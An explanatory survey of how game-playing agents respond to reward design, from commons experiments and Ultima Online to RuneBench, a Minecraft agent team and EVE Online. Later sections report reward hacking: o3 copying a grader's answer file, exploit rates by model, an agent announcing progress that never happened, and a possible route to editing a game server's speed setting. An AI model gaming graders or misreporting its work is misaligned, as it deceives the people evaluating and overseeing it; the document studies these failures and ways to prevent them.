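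Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the apple patches productive for much longer than the other teams because the agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. They did best on the second attempt. From the third, nearly all of them concluded that waiting didn't benefit them, since other agents stripped the patches anyway. When Claude played alongside four other models, it gave up restraint soon after the start because, as it wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The calculation with N agents and one plant leads to the same conclusion, so at that point a better understanding of the game gave Claude no reason to wait.

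The same model behaved differently in a version of Cleanup. It kept cleaning the river while two of the other models almost stopped, and earned much less than it had among copies of itself. One agent can clean the river for the whole group, but leaving apples on the tree doesn't stop the other four from picking them. Guo and colleagues used only three maps and sets of rules per game, so the model rankings are less certain than the general pattern.

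These agents couldn't talk to each other. Talking allows a group to make rules, but the rules still need support. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets GovSim agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws can fine agents for catching too much, move fish between them or expel them from the group. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group but voted them down.

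### The animals of Ultima Online

Human players strained a similar system in Ultima Online, an MMO launched in 1997. Its designers planned an ecology in which rabbits ate grass and wolves ate rabbits. If players killed too many rabbits, the wolves would hunt deer instead, and a dragon that normally ate deer might then attack a village.

The well-known story is that players killed everything too quickly. Richard Garriott, who led the project, spent a long time on the ecology, but players did not behave as he intended, according to the summary of his account in Ultima Codex's *War Stories* (2018). In a VoiceTube transcript, apparently of the same interview, the nearest player killed any deer, rabbit or wolf as soon as it appeared. The team tried making animals less valuable and more numerous, but could not keep up.

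Raph Koster, the game's original lead designer, disputes this in *Did players destroy the UO ecology?* He says the world had a fixed stock of materials such as wool and meat, and a new animal could appear only if enough material was free. Players killed sheep and made huge numbers of shirts to raise their crafting skill, then hoarded the shirts or sold them slowly. The wool never returned to the stock, so the game couldn't create more sheep.

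The team switched off the animals' behaviour for a different reason. The constant searches for food and routes took too much computing power, as Koster explains in *UO's resource system, part 2*. The designers first made the searches less frequent, then put animals to sleep when no player was nearby. The second change alone ruined the large-scale ecology.

The two accounts disagree about the cause, but in both a player had little reason to hold back. Sparing a deer left it for the next hunter, and returning a shirt to the stock would have helped every player a little, but its owner would have lost something. The skill system made this worse by rewarding players for each shirt they made, whether or not anybody needed it. A reward for levels can encourage the same habit in an agent.

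These are designers' recollections, though, and they can't show what a trained agent would do. People hunted partly because it was fun, and nobody knows how much they valued future sheep. An agent is trained only to maximize its reward, so it might ignore shirts or make far more of them than any person would. Players could also talk, form groups and retaliate, unlike the agents in most of the apple experiments.

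Ultima Online eventually switched to spawning animals by region, regardless of the stock of materials. After that, hoarded wool didn't prevent new sheep from appearing, and the species would survive even if players killed every sheep.

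## Game studios: Blade and Soul duels and developers' experience

Ultima Online's designers had to fix faults in the game while customers were playing it. Some game companies now train agents to find such faults before release, and others train agents to play with or against customers. In both cases, the highest-scoring agent may not be the one the studio wants.

### Duels in Blade and Soul

Blade and Soul is a commercial MMO with a duelling mode, in which two players try to reduce each other's health to zero within three minutes. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes how the South Korean company NCSoft trained agents for these duels.

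An agent acts every 0.1 seconds. It picks a skill, such as an attack or an escape, and a direction to move. Skills take time to recharge, so it can also choose to wait. It earns 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss, plus a reward on each step for any change in the health margin:

r = (change in own health) − (change in opponent's health)

Full health counts as 10, so removing all of the opponent's health earns as much as winning. As with OpenAI Five's health reward, losses cancel gains, so an agent can't farm the reward by healing.

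The discount factor of 0.995 gives an effective horizon of 200 steps, or 20 seconds, although Oh and colleagues consider it close to 1 for a duel of at most 1,800 steps. An average duel lasts two minutes, so at the start a win is worth about 0.02 points, the same as immediately removing 0.2 percent of the opponent's health. For most of the duel, the agent therefore tries to improve its health relative to the opponent's. This does little harm here, because a player who keeps doing so usually wins.

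### Three fighting styles

To produce different styles, the researchers added penalties for each step and for distance from the opponent, and changed how much the agent's own health counted relative to the opponent's.

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of the distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
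| Average length of a duel | 67 seconds | 92 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Games won against professionals | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 10 |

When both fighters lose the same amount of health, the aggressive and balanced agents neither gain nor lose reward, but the defensive agent loses some. The defensive agent also has no incentive to finish quickly, and its duels nearly always ran to the time limit. The Neural MMO organisers also used penalties to produce cautious agents, but Oh and colleagues published their reward weights. They changed several weights at once, so the results don't show which change made the defensive agent stall.

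The time penalty per step is too small to make dying quickly worthwhile. A loss subtracts 10 points, while the aggressive agent's time penalty adds up to only 0.008/(1 − 0.995) = 1.6 after discounting, even if the duel never ends.

The three agents trained at the same time, and each regularly added a copy of itself to a shared pool of opponents. At first, 80 percent of an agent's opponents were recent versions. That share fell to 10 percent as training went on, so that agents would not forget how to beat older versions. OpenAI Five also trained against its earlier versions, but they all came from a single line of training. The final agents trained for two weeks, the equivalent of four years of play.

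To test the shared pool, the researchers trained three more agents, each against only its own style, then compared both sets against unfamiliar opponents of the other two styles. The shared pool raised the defensive agent's win rate from 57 to 75 percent and the balanced agent's from 72 to 80. The aggressive agent won 65 percent with or without it. Oh and colleagues suggest that the aggressive agent forces every opponent into a brawl, so its experience is much the same whichever style it faces.

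The agents also had an exploration problem that a new reward would not have fixed. A character moves so little in 0.1 seconds that a single choice of direction has little effect. With nine movement options, an untrained agent has about a one in 387 million chance of making the same choice ten times in a row. The agents' movement stayed random until the researchers made each choice last one second, after which they learned to approach and retreat.

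### Against professionals

The agents won 21 of 34 games (62 percent) against five professional players. Two of the five, both former world champions, tested the agents before the 2018 world championship and could play as many games as they liked. The other three played them at the championship, where the agents won three of seven games. To make the games fair, both sides used the same character class and skills, and the agents' actions were delayed by 230 milliseconds, about a professional's reaction time.

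The aggressive agent did by far the best against people, although 12 games is a small sample. In interviews after the first test, the researchers learned that people often need a break between exchanges, which this agent never allowed. It had no such advantage when the three agents each played 1,000 games against an agent trained without style rewards. The aggressive agent won 60 percent of those games, slightly less than the other two.

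A duel leaves out most of what makes long-term play difficult in an MMO. Each fight starts afresh, so a player has no reason to save a potion, train a skill for next week or avoid making an enemy. The fighters don't gather, trade or choose their equipment, and one player's gain in health margin is the other's loss, so neither benefits from cooperating. The longest plan an agent needs is to keep a skill ready for later in the fight. Constant attack suits such a contest, but its success there is little evidence of how an agent should play over a month outside the arena.

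### What developers said in 2020

For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who made agents for commercial games. Seven worked at large studios, four at small independent ones and six at industrial research labs. Two of the 17 worked on MMOs. The studio developers mostly wrote scripts, while the lab researchers trained agents as prototypes, not for release. The sample is small, so the interviews can show which problems exist but not how common they are.

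Seven participants stressed that designers need control over how an agent behaves. A designer who trained creatures for an MMO described repeatedly setting a goal, training the agent, watching it and adjusting the settings. Each round took days. The process was particularly awkward for sandbox games, where players choose their own goals, because the designer had to turn every idea into a specific task before seeing how it played.

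The same designer had learned to distrust unusually high returns, which came from reward hacking. Training graphs were useful only when the reward exactly matched the desired outcome. Another participant said that better numbers didn't necessarily mean a better experience for players, and preferred to ask whether an agent was fun to play against.

All the engineers who used reinforcement learning said it needed a huge amount of play. One engineer's game produced only five samples per second, so a single experiment would have taken weeks.

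Training has since become much faster. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) report cutting the training time for a goalkeeper in the football game EA Sports FC 25 from as much as four days to about 12 hours, so a developer can start a run in the evening and test the result the next morning. In Battlefield 6, a shooting game also by Electronic Arts (EA), soldiers learned to move around in about two hours.

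Setting the reward is still difficult. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) asked an expert and a language model to tune the reward weights for a racing agent. Both saw only statistics from the previous rounds, not the driving. The expert's fourth revision produced an agent that completed 94 percent of its laps. After one more revision, the figure fell to 26 percent, and about half the runs timed out. The language model made smaller changes, and its agent reached 80 percent. The test used one expert and one track, so it can't show which is better at tuning rewards, but the drop shows how easily an adjustment can ruin a working reward. Afonso and colleagues add that good weights may stop working when the game's rules or levels change, which happens often in an MMO.

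Gotojuch (2025), in *Controlled Design of Human-Like Agents with Context-Guided Learning*, counts only a handful of commercial games in 30 years whose characters used learned behaviour while people played. Designers want behaviour they can understand, test and change, and neural networks make all three harder.

### Roller Champions

Roller Champions is a Ubisoft skating game for two teams of three. Ubisoft wanted agents that would be fun to play with as well as strong. The agents had to serve as practice opponents and replace players who lost their connection. A team must carry the ball through a series of checkpoints in order before it can score, and it can complete extra laps to make the goal worth more. If it loses the ball, it can lose all that progress.

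Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, gave every member of a team a reward of 2 for each point scored. Because scoring takes so many steps, they also rewarded agents for each checkpoint, by 0.05 times its number in the sequence.

They then tried extra rewards for passing the ball and for skating on the walls. The agents exploited both and stopped scoring. The wall reward was at most 0.003 per decision, compared with 2 points for a goal, but staying at the top of the wall has a return of 0.003/(1−γ), which exceeds 2 if the effective horizon is longer than about 667 decisions. A long horizon could make the wall the better choice, as it did with the boat's lagoon. Iskander and colleagues don't give γ. If the horizon was shorter, the agents had settled for an easy reward although scoring would have earned more.

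Removing the extra rewards solved the problem. Agents rewarded only for checkpoints and goals still learned to pass and to skate on the walls when it helped them keep the ball or avoid opponents.

The size of the penalty a team received when its opponent earned a reward changed how the agents played. When the penalty equalled the reward, they defended carefully and never tried for goals worth several points. When it was half the reward, they often tried for such goals and also defended well. With no penalty, they quickly learned to score several points at once but took longer to learn to defend. The developers could adjust the penalty to produce different levels of difficulty.

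The agents kept improving for up to 100 million steps, but the developers sometimes preferred a version from 30 to 40 million steps because later ones were more predictable. The developers also ended each training episode after one goal and hid the score and the remaining time from the agents, which let the same agent play in several game modes but kept it from learning to protect a lead in the last minute. Iskander and colleagues report no survey of players, so they give no measure of how much fun the agents were.

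### Why a studio may not want the best player

An agent trained to win may be unpleasant to play against. Sestini and colleagues argue that people can find a superhuman opponent frustrating, and that a goalkeeper should behave like a human professional. One designer in the 2020 interviews said an enemy's job is to die convincingly, so players must be able to anticipate its moves. Two developers found it harder to make a good opponent for beginners than for experts.

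Long-term planning can also make a game worse. A wolf in an MMO that was rewarded for surviving as long as possible might, with a long enough horizon, learn to avoid every player, so nobody could fight it. A merchant that maximised its wealth over a year might buy up all the iron and stop new players from making swords. Attacking whoever comes near is short-sighted, but it is the right behaviour for the wolf, though it would be a fault in an agent standing in for an absent guild member.

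### Scripts with small learned parts

Studios can limit what an agent has to learn. In EA Sports FC 25, a script decides when the goalkeeper should try to save a shot, and a small neural network controls the goalkeeper's position the rest of the time. Collecting the network's inputs and computing a position must take no more than 200 microseconds, because the game has to run on ordinary consoles. The new goalkeeper saved 10 percent more shots than the scripted one, and playtesters thought it moved more like a person.

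*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) describes an earlier test in which an experienced player played 400 short games against the learned and scripted goalkeepers without knowing which was in goal. The player found the learned goalkeeper more realistic and more enjoyable. This is only one person's opinion, but it measures what the studio cares about more directly than a reward does.

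The Battlefield 6 soldiers also combine learned and scripted control. A learned component steers them around obstacles, while scripts choose the destination and handle the shooting. They won 11 of 20 duels against fully scripted soldiers. Sestini and colleagues were satisfied with this nearly even result because they wanted movement that looked natural.

Dividing the work this way gives an agent fewer ways to hack its reward. A network that only positions a goalkeeper can't abandon the match to collect points elsewhere. In an MMO, a script could send a character to its apprenticeship and leave only the fights along the way to a trained policy. That policy would need to plan only seconds ahead, but the character would follow only the long-term plans that its designers had thought of.

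The learned part can still fail. Gotojuch tested learned components inside a scripted agent for 60 Seconds!, a commercial game in which the player rushes to collect supplies. Gotojuch modelled the agent on the top-scoring 7 percent of players, but it didn't outperform the 18,947 people in the comparison. Gotojuch blames unstable training software and the agent's limited view of the game, among other things. The design includes scripted fallbacks, so a studio can control what happens when the network performs badly.

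### Demonstrations and preferences

Designers can demonstrate a style of play that they can't put into numbers. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent for an open-world shooting game at EA that learned from about five minutes of a designer's play. It looked up what the designer had done in similar situations and did the same. Designers could take over during the game to correct the agent and teach it styles such as sniping or sneaking past enemies.

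This agent had no reward to exploit. However, it could get stuck in situations the designer had never shown it, so the developers added rules for getting around obstacles. It also didn't necessarily pursue long-term goals. A participant in the 2020 interviews warned from experience that agents that copy customers instead of designers can pick up toxic behaviour.

Designers can also shape an agent's style by comparing clips of its behavior. In Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, a simulated agent had learned to reach a goal quickly but scraped along the walls. The researchers, acting as designers, looked at pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the style they wanted. A second network learned to predict these choices and supplied a style reward. After 50 comparisons, the agent took a more natural path.

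The researchers first added this style reward to the original reward, but when the style reward was too large, the agent went to the spot farthest from any wall and stayed there. They then rewarded only changes in the style score, subtracting the previous step's reward each time, and reported better results.

They present this as potential-based shaping, which never changes the best policy. If so, it can't make a slower, more central path the best one when the original reward favours speed. Their description leaves out the discount factor, though, and that makes a difference. If Φ is the style score, the bonus for a step from s to s′ can be written as

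Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1−γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is true potential-based shaping. The rest is a small steady reward for good style, equal to 1 percent of the style score when γ is 0.99. This reward can change which path is best, which may be why the method worked but also means the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't hold.

Microsoft Research also let the designer set a minimum performance, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds. The training program increased the weight of the style reward until the agent became too slow, then reduced it. A designer can understand a limit in seconds much more easily than a ratio between two rewards.

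### When an exploit is useful

Before release, a studio may want an agent that plays as ruthlessly as possible. Early Roller Champions agents always skated together, and the developers suspected that the speed bonus for following another skater was too strong. They reduced it, and later agents spread out. The agents also used a dodge to reverse direction abruptly, so the developers changed that move too. Crowding doesn't always indicate a fault in the game, however. Agents trained for only 12 million steps also crowded together, apparently because they hadn't yet learned to use the whole arena.

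*Balancing Player Experience without Players* (Ojala, 2025) describes how the Finnish company Supercell used thousands of agents to test mo.co, in which groups of players fight monsters. Developers trained agents on each update, adjusted the equipment and monsters, and then retrained the agents. They did not use the agents as opponents, according to PocketGamer.biz's *How Mo.co used AI to test the player experience*. If the agents favoured an item, that was a sign it was too powerful.

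The agents missed one of the best strategies. A weapon called Squid Blades makes players invisible if they haven't attacked recently, so a team of four can sneak past the monsters straight to the boss. But Supercell had added rewards for hitting and killing monsters, and the agents kept stopping to fight. Completing the dungeon earned the largest reward, but teams got it whether they sneaked or fought, and fighting also earned the kill rewards. Increasing the completion reward would favour sneaking only if sneaking were faster or safer.

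The developers then tried rewarding agents only for damaging the boss, killing it and staying alive. Some agents learned to sneak, but many never found the boss. Ojala now considers exploration the main problem. One remedy that worked was to reduce the reward for each part of the map every time an agent saw it.

An exploit is useful to testers only if a player would also benefit from it. Supercell would have learned something about the weapon from an agent sneaking to the boss, but it learned only about the training from one farming kill rewards, because those rewards don't exist for players. An agent's failure can still be informative. Zhao and colleagues trained an agent for a mobile game, and it kept trying to buy upgrades it couldn't afford. The designers asked people about this and concluded that the game needed clearer signs of which actions were available.

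The same paper describes an exploit that depended on a weak opponent. In a two-a-side ball game, agents earned 1 point for scoring and 0.8 for winning the ball, and lost the same amounts when the other side did either. One agent held the ball in its own half until time ran out, because the scripted opponents never chased it there. If a failed attack always loses the ball, attacking gains reward on average only when it succeeds more than 44 percent of the time, ignoring whatever happens next. Other agents with the same rewards learned to score. A tester could learn from the exploit that the scripted opponents needed to chase the ball.

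Testing agents also need an incentive to explore beyond the winning route. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) describes Wuji, a system that balances winning against exploring. Its developers used it in two commercial games and a simple maze to look for crashes, poor balance, errors in the rules and places where players get stuck. Some developers had doubts about such research. In *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022), one objected to an experiment with faults planted in advance: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". MMO testers must also check fairness and balance in a world that keeps changing, according to *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025).

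Agents don't get bored, so their play can't show a studio that a well-balanced game is dull. Supercell later said that mo.co quickly became stale for most players, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Mo Co is underperforming and will be rebooted (again)*.

After release, players look for weaknesses in the agents. If they find a kind of shot that the football goalkeeper always misses, Sestini and colleagues can retrain the agent on that situation in two to four hours. Each retraining increases the risk that the goalkeeper will lose a skill it had already learned.

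## Language-model agents in RuneScape, Minecraft and EVE Online

Unlike EA's football goalkeeper, which learned to position itself by training in the game, a language-model agent can start a game it has never practised, with a goal written in plain words. It typically writes and runs a short program, such as one that makes its character walk to a mine and dig iron, then reads the text that comes back and writes the next program. Nobody adjusts the model while it plays, and it receives no reward at each step.

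Language-model agents have already played commercial MMOs. In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, Downing (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cleared the game's starting zone for orcs in 40 minutes without dying. It played on a private server and used the server's network data instead of a picture of the world. A starting zone leads new players from one quest to the next, so the agent seldom had to choose a long-term goal.

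When a language model plays without being trained in the game, no discount factor applies to its in-game rewards. A time limit can still make a long-term plan worthless, and the agent can lose track of a plan if its notes are poor. Exploration is easier because the model's training data probably included guides to the game, so it doesn't have to find an apprenticeship by random play. A badly chosen score can still distort how the agent plays, because it picks a plan to suit the scoring described in its instructions.

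### Total experience in RuneScape

RuneScape is an MMO in which characters gain experience points in skills such as mining, cooking and magic by using them. *RuneBench* (Bittker, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests how well coding agents do this. The agents write programs that control a character on a copy of the game server. They also get a folder of skill guides, item statistics and quest walkthroughs from the game's wiki.

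The underlying toolkit, *RS-SDK*, simplifies the game for bots. Characters level up faster than in the original and never tire from running. Chat is off by default to protect agents from scams and from messages that contain hidden instructions.

Bittker first told agents to gain as much experience as possible in one skill within a fixed time. In the earlier version described in *rs-bench*, these tasks lasted 10 or 30 minutes. The game ran at eight times normal speed, so 30 minutes allowed four hours of play. Bittker found that this score penalized exploration, and the winning strategy was often a simple grind with as few stops as possible.

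An example with invented numbers shows why. One agent grinds for 100 points a minute. Another makes only 20 points a minute for the first 20 minutes while it prepares, such as by earning better tools, and then makes 250 a minute.

| Length of the task | Grinding | Preparing first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3,000 | 400 + 2,500 = 2,900 |
| 60 minutes | 6,000 | 400 + 10,000 = 10,400 |

The totals are equal at about 30 minutes and 40 seconds, so grinding is the right choice in a 30-minute task, and a model that planned better would be more likely to grind. The choice between rats and training had the same problem when the world reset too early.

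Exploration does even worse when success is uncertain. If the preparation works only half the time, and the agent goes back to grinding after 20 minutes when it fails, the agent's expected total in a 30-minute task is 2,150 points. The task has to last more than about 41 minutes before preparing has a higher expected total than grinding.

Reading the guides is also a kind of preparation. Bittker tried shorter tasks, but they penalised models that read for many minutes before acting and models that produced text slowly. At 100 points a minute, an agent that reads for five minutes forgoes 500 points, a third of what it could earn in a 15-minute task and a sixth in a 30-minute one.

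### The best 15 seconds

Bittker changed the score to the highest rate of experience gain in any 15-second window. In the example, the grinding agent's best window scores 25 points and the other agent's scores 62.5. An agent that prepares first now wins any task that lasts long enough for it to reach the higher rate, and time spent reading doesn't lower its score. Bittker could have made the tasks longer instead, but considers their long running time the benchmark's biggest remaining problem.

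Bittker reports that the winning runs used many locations, tricks and methods as the characters levelled up. This is an impression, with no count of the strategies used under each score, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The published task list, *runebench*, has 32 tasks, with a 15-minute and a 30-minute task for each of 16 skills. Bittker warns that the small number of runs and the complexity of the game add a lot of noise to comparisons between models.

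The new score also doesn't measure how long an agent keeps up its rate, which a designer might care about. An agent that earns 250 points a minute for only the last 15 seconds gets the same score as one that does so for ten minutes. The score also favors activities that give points in bursts. An activity that gives 100 points once a minute scores 100 in its best 15-second window, while one that spreads the same points evenly scores 25.

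### Saving up for one burst

One human player's experience shows how much a peak rate can differ from normal progress. PC Gamer's *MMO player grinds god-awful minigame tokens for 8 years* describes a RuneScape player who spent eight years collecting rewards from an obstacle course, then cashed them all in at once. The player gained 178 million points in the Agility skill in under a minute, a rate of 10.8 billion an hour, though the game's own tracker stopped at 2.147 billion.

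Another player estimated that the project took about 4,800 hours, which makes the true average about 37,000 points an hour, or 155 per 15 seconds. The rate in the final minute would have yielded about 45 million points per 15 seconds.

An agent in RuneBench could do something similar on a small scale. This is an inference, because Bittker reports no run in which it happened. Agility isn't among the 16 skills, but Prayer is, and characters raise it by burying bones. Suppose an agent finds a bone every 30 seconds and earns 5 points for burying it. If it buries each bone straight away, it earns 5 points in its best window. If it saves ten and buries them within 15 seconds, it earns 50. Its score is then ten times higher, although it earns 300 points in 30 minutes either way.

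The length of the window determines how much an agent can gain from this. With a steady income, saving everything for one window can multiply the score by at most the length of the task divided by the length of the window. These are the figures for a 30-minute task, with the two agents from the earlier example:

| Window | Best window when grinding | Best window when preparing first | Largest gain from saving up |
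|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 25 | 62.5 | 120 times |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3 times |
| 30 minutes | 3,000 | 2,900 | None |

A 10-minute window would still favour preparation in this example, but it would leave much less to gain from saving up and would require the agent to sustain its higher rate for a while. However, an agent that needs 25 minutes to prepare would get credit for only five minutes at the higher rate.

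Other scores for the same game reward different behaviour. The *RS-SDK* leaderboard ranks bots by high total level and low playing time. Early levels in RuneScape take less experience than later ones, so a bot can climb the leaderboard by raising every skill a little without mastering any. The earlier version of the benchmark had tasks for collecting gold in 15 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours. Near the end of such a task, an agent has little reason to buy a better pickaxe, even if a player who planned to continue would buy one.

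### Four agents and a dragon

Minecraft players gather materials in a world made of blocks, and can finish the game by killing a creature called the Ender Dragon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four of Google DeepMind's agents did this in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents' instructions about the game were a single paragraph telling them to start in a newly generated world and defeat the dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode. The instructions gave no points for iron, levels or exploration, so the agents had no intermediate reward to farm.

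The route has 13 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. The players need iron tools and diamonds, then a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether. There they collect materials for twelve "Eyes of Ender", which they use to find and open a second portal that leads to the dragon.

Ten minutes into the run, one agent used the game's chat to propose a division of labour, and another replied with a different plan. They soon settled on roles: one looked for food and supplies, one mined diamonds, one made tools and one prepared the portal to the Nether, which they lit after an hour and 42 minutes. Nobody had assigned these roles. The researchers had told the agents to keep shared notes and build reusable tools, but not what to write down or build.

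The team had to recover from many setbacks. In one case, an agent drowned and dropped all twelve Eyes of Ender, which would disappear after a few minutes. That agent and another each told a third where the items were and when they would disappear, and the third agent picked them up with two and a half minutes left.

The players died 605 times, sometimes deliberately. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four jumped into the void within six minutes because the dragon was stuck and would reset if everyone left. Human players do the same. Under Neural MMO's old reward of −1 per death, the team would have lost 605 points. If that penalty had been the only reward, the safest policy would have been to stay in the village.

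The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours, half of the run. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing it, but the team didn't concentrate on them until about 21 hours into the run, when one agent pointed out the problem and found a way to climb the pillars. Destroying all ten took four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

A designer might have tried to speed this up by rewarding damage to the dragon. This would have had the same fault as the reward for healing in Pokémon Red. The dragon would recover while the crystals stood, so the agents could keep earning the reward until they destroyed them. A one-time bonus for destroying each crystal would have been safer, but the designer would have needed to know the solution in advance.

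### Why the plan held together

The run shows that agents can pursue a goal for more than a day without a reward for each step. But they didn't have to discover the route. Faldor and colleagues note that the model had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, and that the run doesn't test whether it could play an unfamiliar game. An untrained reinforcement learning agent rewarded only for killing the dragon would almost certainly never have killed it. The hard part for these agents was turning what the model had learned into working programs.

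The four agents wrote 2,783 programs, of which 22 percent ended in an error. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, so the agents had to carry their long-term plan from one program to the next in notes and messages. Early in the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the software for crafting items. All four later used a function with the fix, in a total of 655 programs.

Without a score, the team also depended on honest reports of progress. One agent's program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected this two minutes later. One second after burning to death, another agent reported that it was returning with twelve units of blaze powder, a material for the Eyes of Ender. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. If the others had believed the report, they might have planned around materials that no longer existed.

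Faldor and colleagues describe a single run on Easy difficulty, so the success rate is unknown. The agents' programs could read the dragon's internal state and the exact positions of blocks behind solid rock, neither of which human players can see. A typical person takes about 45 hours to finish the game, although the fastest recorded run from a random world took under seven minutes. Two hobby projects had also recently killed the dragon. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other took place in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

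In another run, the testing company Vals AI let GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours, and it got further than any other model in that test. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that the agent stored its best items in a chest, but an exploding monster destroyed both the chest and the agent's bed, where it would have reappeared after dying. The agent then farmed potatoes for several hours.

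A score didn't necessarily cause this apparent grinding. A character without equipment needs food, and farming is a safe task that an agent can repeat with one working program. The model's behaviour isn't evidence of a mood, although the headline calls it "defeated". DeepMind's team had also lost valuable items, but its members could recover them for one another and had shared notes about what to do next.

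### Shortcuts in longer tasks

Faldor and colleagues found no cheating in the Minecraft run. They had instructed the agents to pursue the goal rather than exploit flaws, and a fifth agent, the Observer, watched for violations throughout. The Observer used the same model as the players, so it could have shared their blind spots, but the researchers also checked a sample of the logs. The agents also had few opportunities to cheat, because cheat commands were off, the programs could not write files, and the game server recorded the dragon's death in its own log.

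Agents in less protected environments do take shortcuts, and the length of a task doesn't prevent this. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman gave 13 language models office and programming tasks, such as searching logs or training a small prediction model. One task was to find certain records in a large log file, which took about eight actions to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead found the grading system's answer file and copied the answers in two actions.

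The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, used an exploit in only 0.6 percent of runs. R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples of good answers. None of this training was on the benchmark, so a habit of exploiting scores may carry over from other tasks. The comparison can't prove this, because their later training differed in other ways too. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

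Thaman also joined tasks into chains, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Models rarely cheated in chains of one or two steps and cheated somewhat more often in chains of three or four. The rate rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. If models were equally likely to cheat at every step, the average rate of 8.1 percent at five steps would imply about 6.5 percent at four and 11 percent at seven. The observed rate rose more than this between four and five steps and did not rise further after that.

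Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first one an agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. An agent that can't tell whether honest work will pass has more reason to look for another way to pass. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so the 13 models produced 65 five-step chains, and 8.1 percent of those is about five.

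The evidence that harder tasks lead to more exploitation is stronger. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding any new shortcuts. Successful solutions that used no shortcuts took a median of 23 actions instead of 12, and all 13 models exploited shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the increase for Sonnet is too small to be reliable on its own. In an MMO, reaching a goal without shortcuts can take thousands of actions, so a shortcut would save far more work than in these tasks. But the tasks had a limit of 15 minutes, so they don't show how an agent would behave over a day or a month.

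To remove the shortcuts, Thaman hid the grading files, checked each step and protected the grading programs from changes. Together, these measures cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, a drop of 88 percent. Protecting the grading process alone reduced exploits by about 42 percent, and restricting access to files alone reduced them by about 37 percent.

RuneBench's designers face the same issue. In the version that *rs-bench* describes, the game server runs in the same container as the task, and one line in a settings file sets the server's speed. The toolkit's suggested values range from the normal 600 milliseconds per game step down to 30. An agent that could edit this file might speed up the game and collect more experience per minute without playing any better. Bittker doesn't report that any agent tried this, and the agents may have had no access to the file. Running the server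 on a separate machine would rule this out.

### EVE Online without a score

EVE Online is a space MMO that opened in 2003, in which thousands of players share one universe, trade across thousands of star systems and form alliances that fight wars. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) present a research partnership between Google DeepMind and the game's maker, Fenris Creations. They want to develop four abilities that the game demands:

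| Ability | What an agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| Continual learning | Learn new skills without losing old ones while the world changes |
| Memory | Store and find knowledge over much longer periods than a model can now take in at once |
| Long-term planning | Plan over weeks, months or years |
| Dealing with many others | Cooperate, compete, negotiate and trade on a large scale |

An agent trained by reinforcement learning would need a very long horizon for the third ability. At one decision per second, a 30-day horizon would be about 2.6 million steps, with a discount factor of about 0.9999996. OpenAI Five's 14-minute horizon is roughly 3,000 times shorter. A language-model agent could instead write down a plan for the month, as the Minecraft team did for a day, but it would still need a way to tell whether the plan was going well.

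EVE Online has no final victory. Moufarek and Bolton write that Google DeepMind's earlier agents could master games with clear objectives, but that "the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books". The company's more recent agent, SIMA 2, follows instructions in ordinary language rather than maximising a score, so someone still has to decide what to ask for. If researchers told an agent to be as rich as possible after 30 days, it would have no reason to build a factory that takes five weeks to repay its cost. On the last day, it would also have no reason to stay loyal to its allies. A longer deadline would only postpone these problems.

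The research begins on an offline copy of EVE Online, where agents can't harm customers. Players create the live game's prices, alliances and wars, so the offline copy would need another source for them. If the other traders are copies of the same model, an agent might learn to deal with that model's habits rather than with people. The next stage is EVE Frontier, a related game that people and agents would share, in which players can program structures and the rules can change. DeepMind says it would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only once their abilities are mature.

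The August 2026 announcement contains no results from agents playing the game. The partnership's first product is a help system for new players, which uses Gemini to pass on answers that experienced players have given to beginners' questions.
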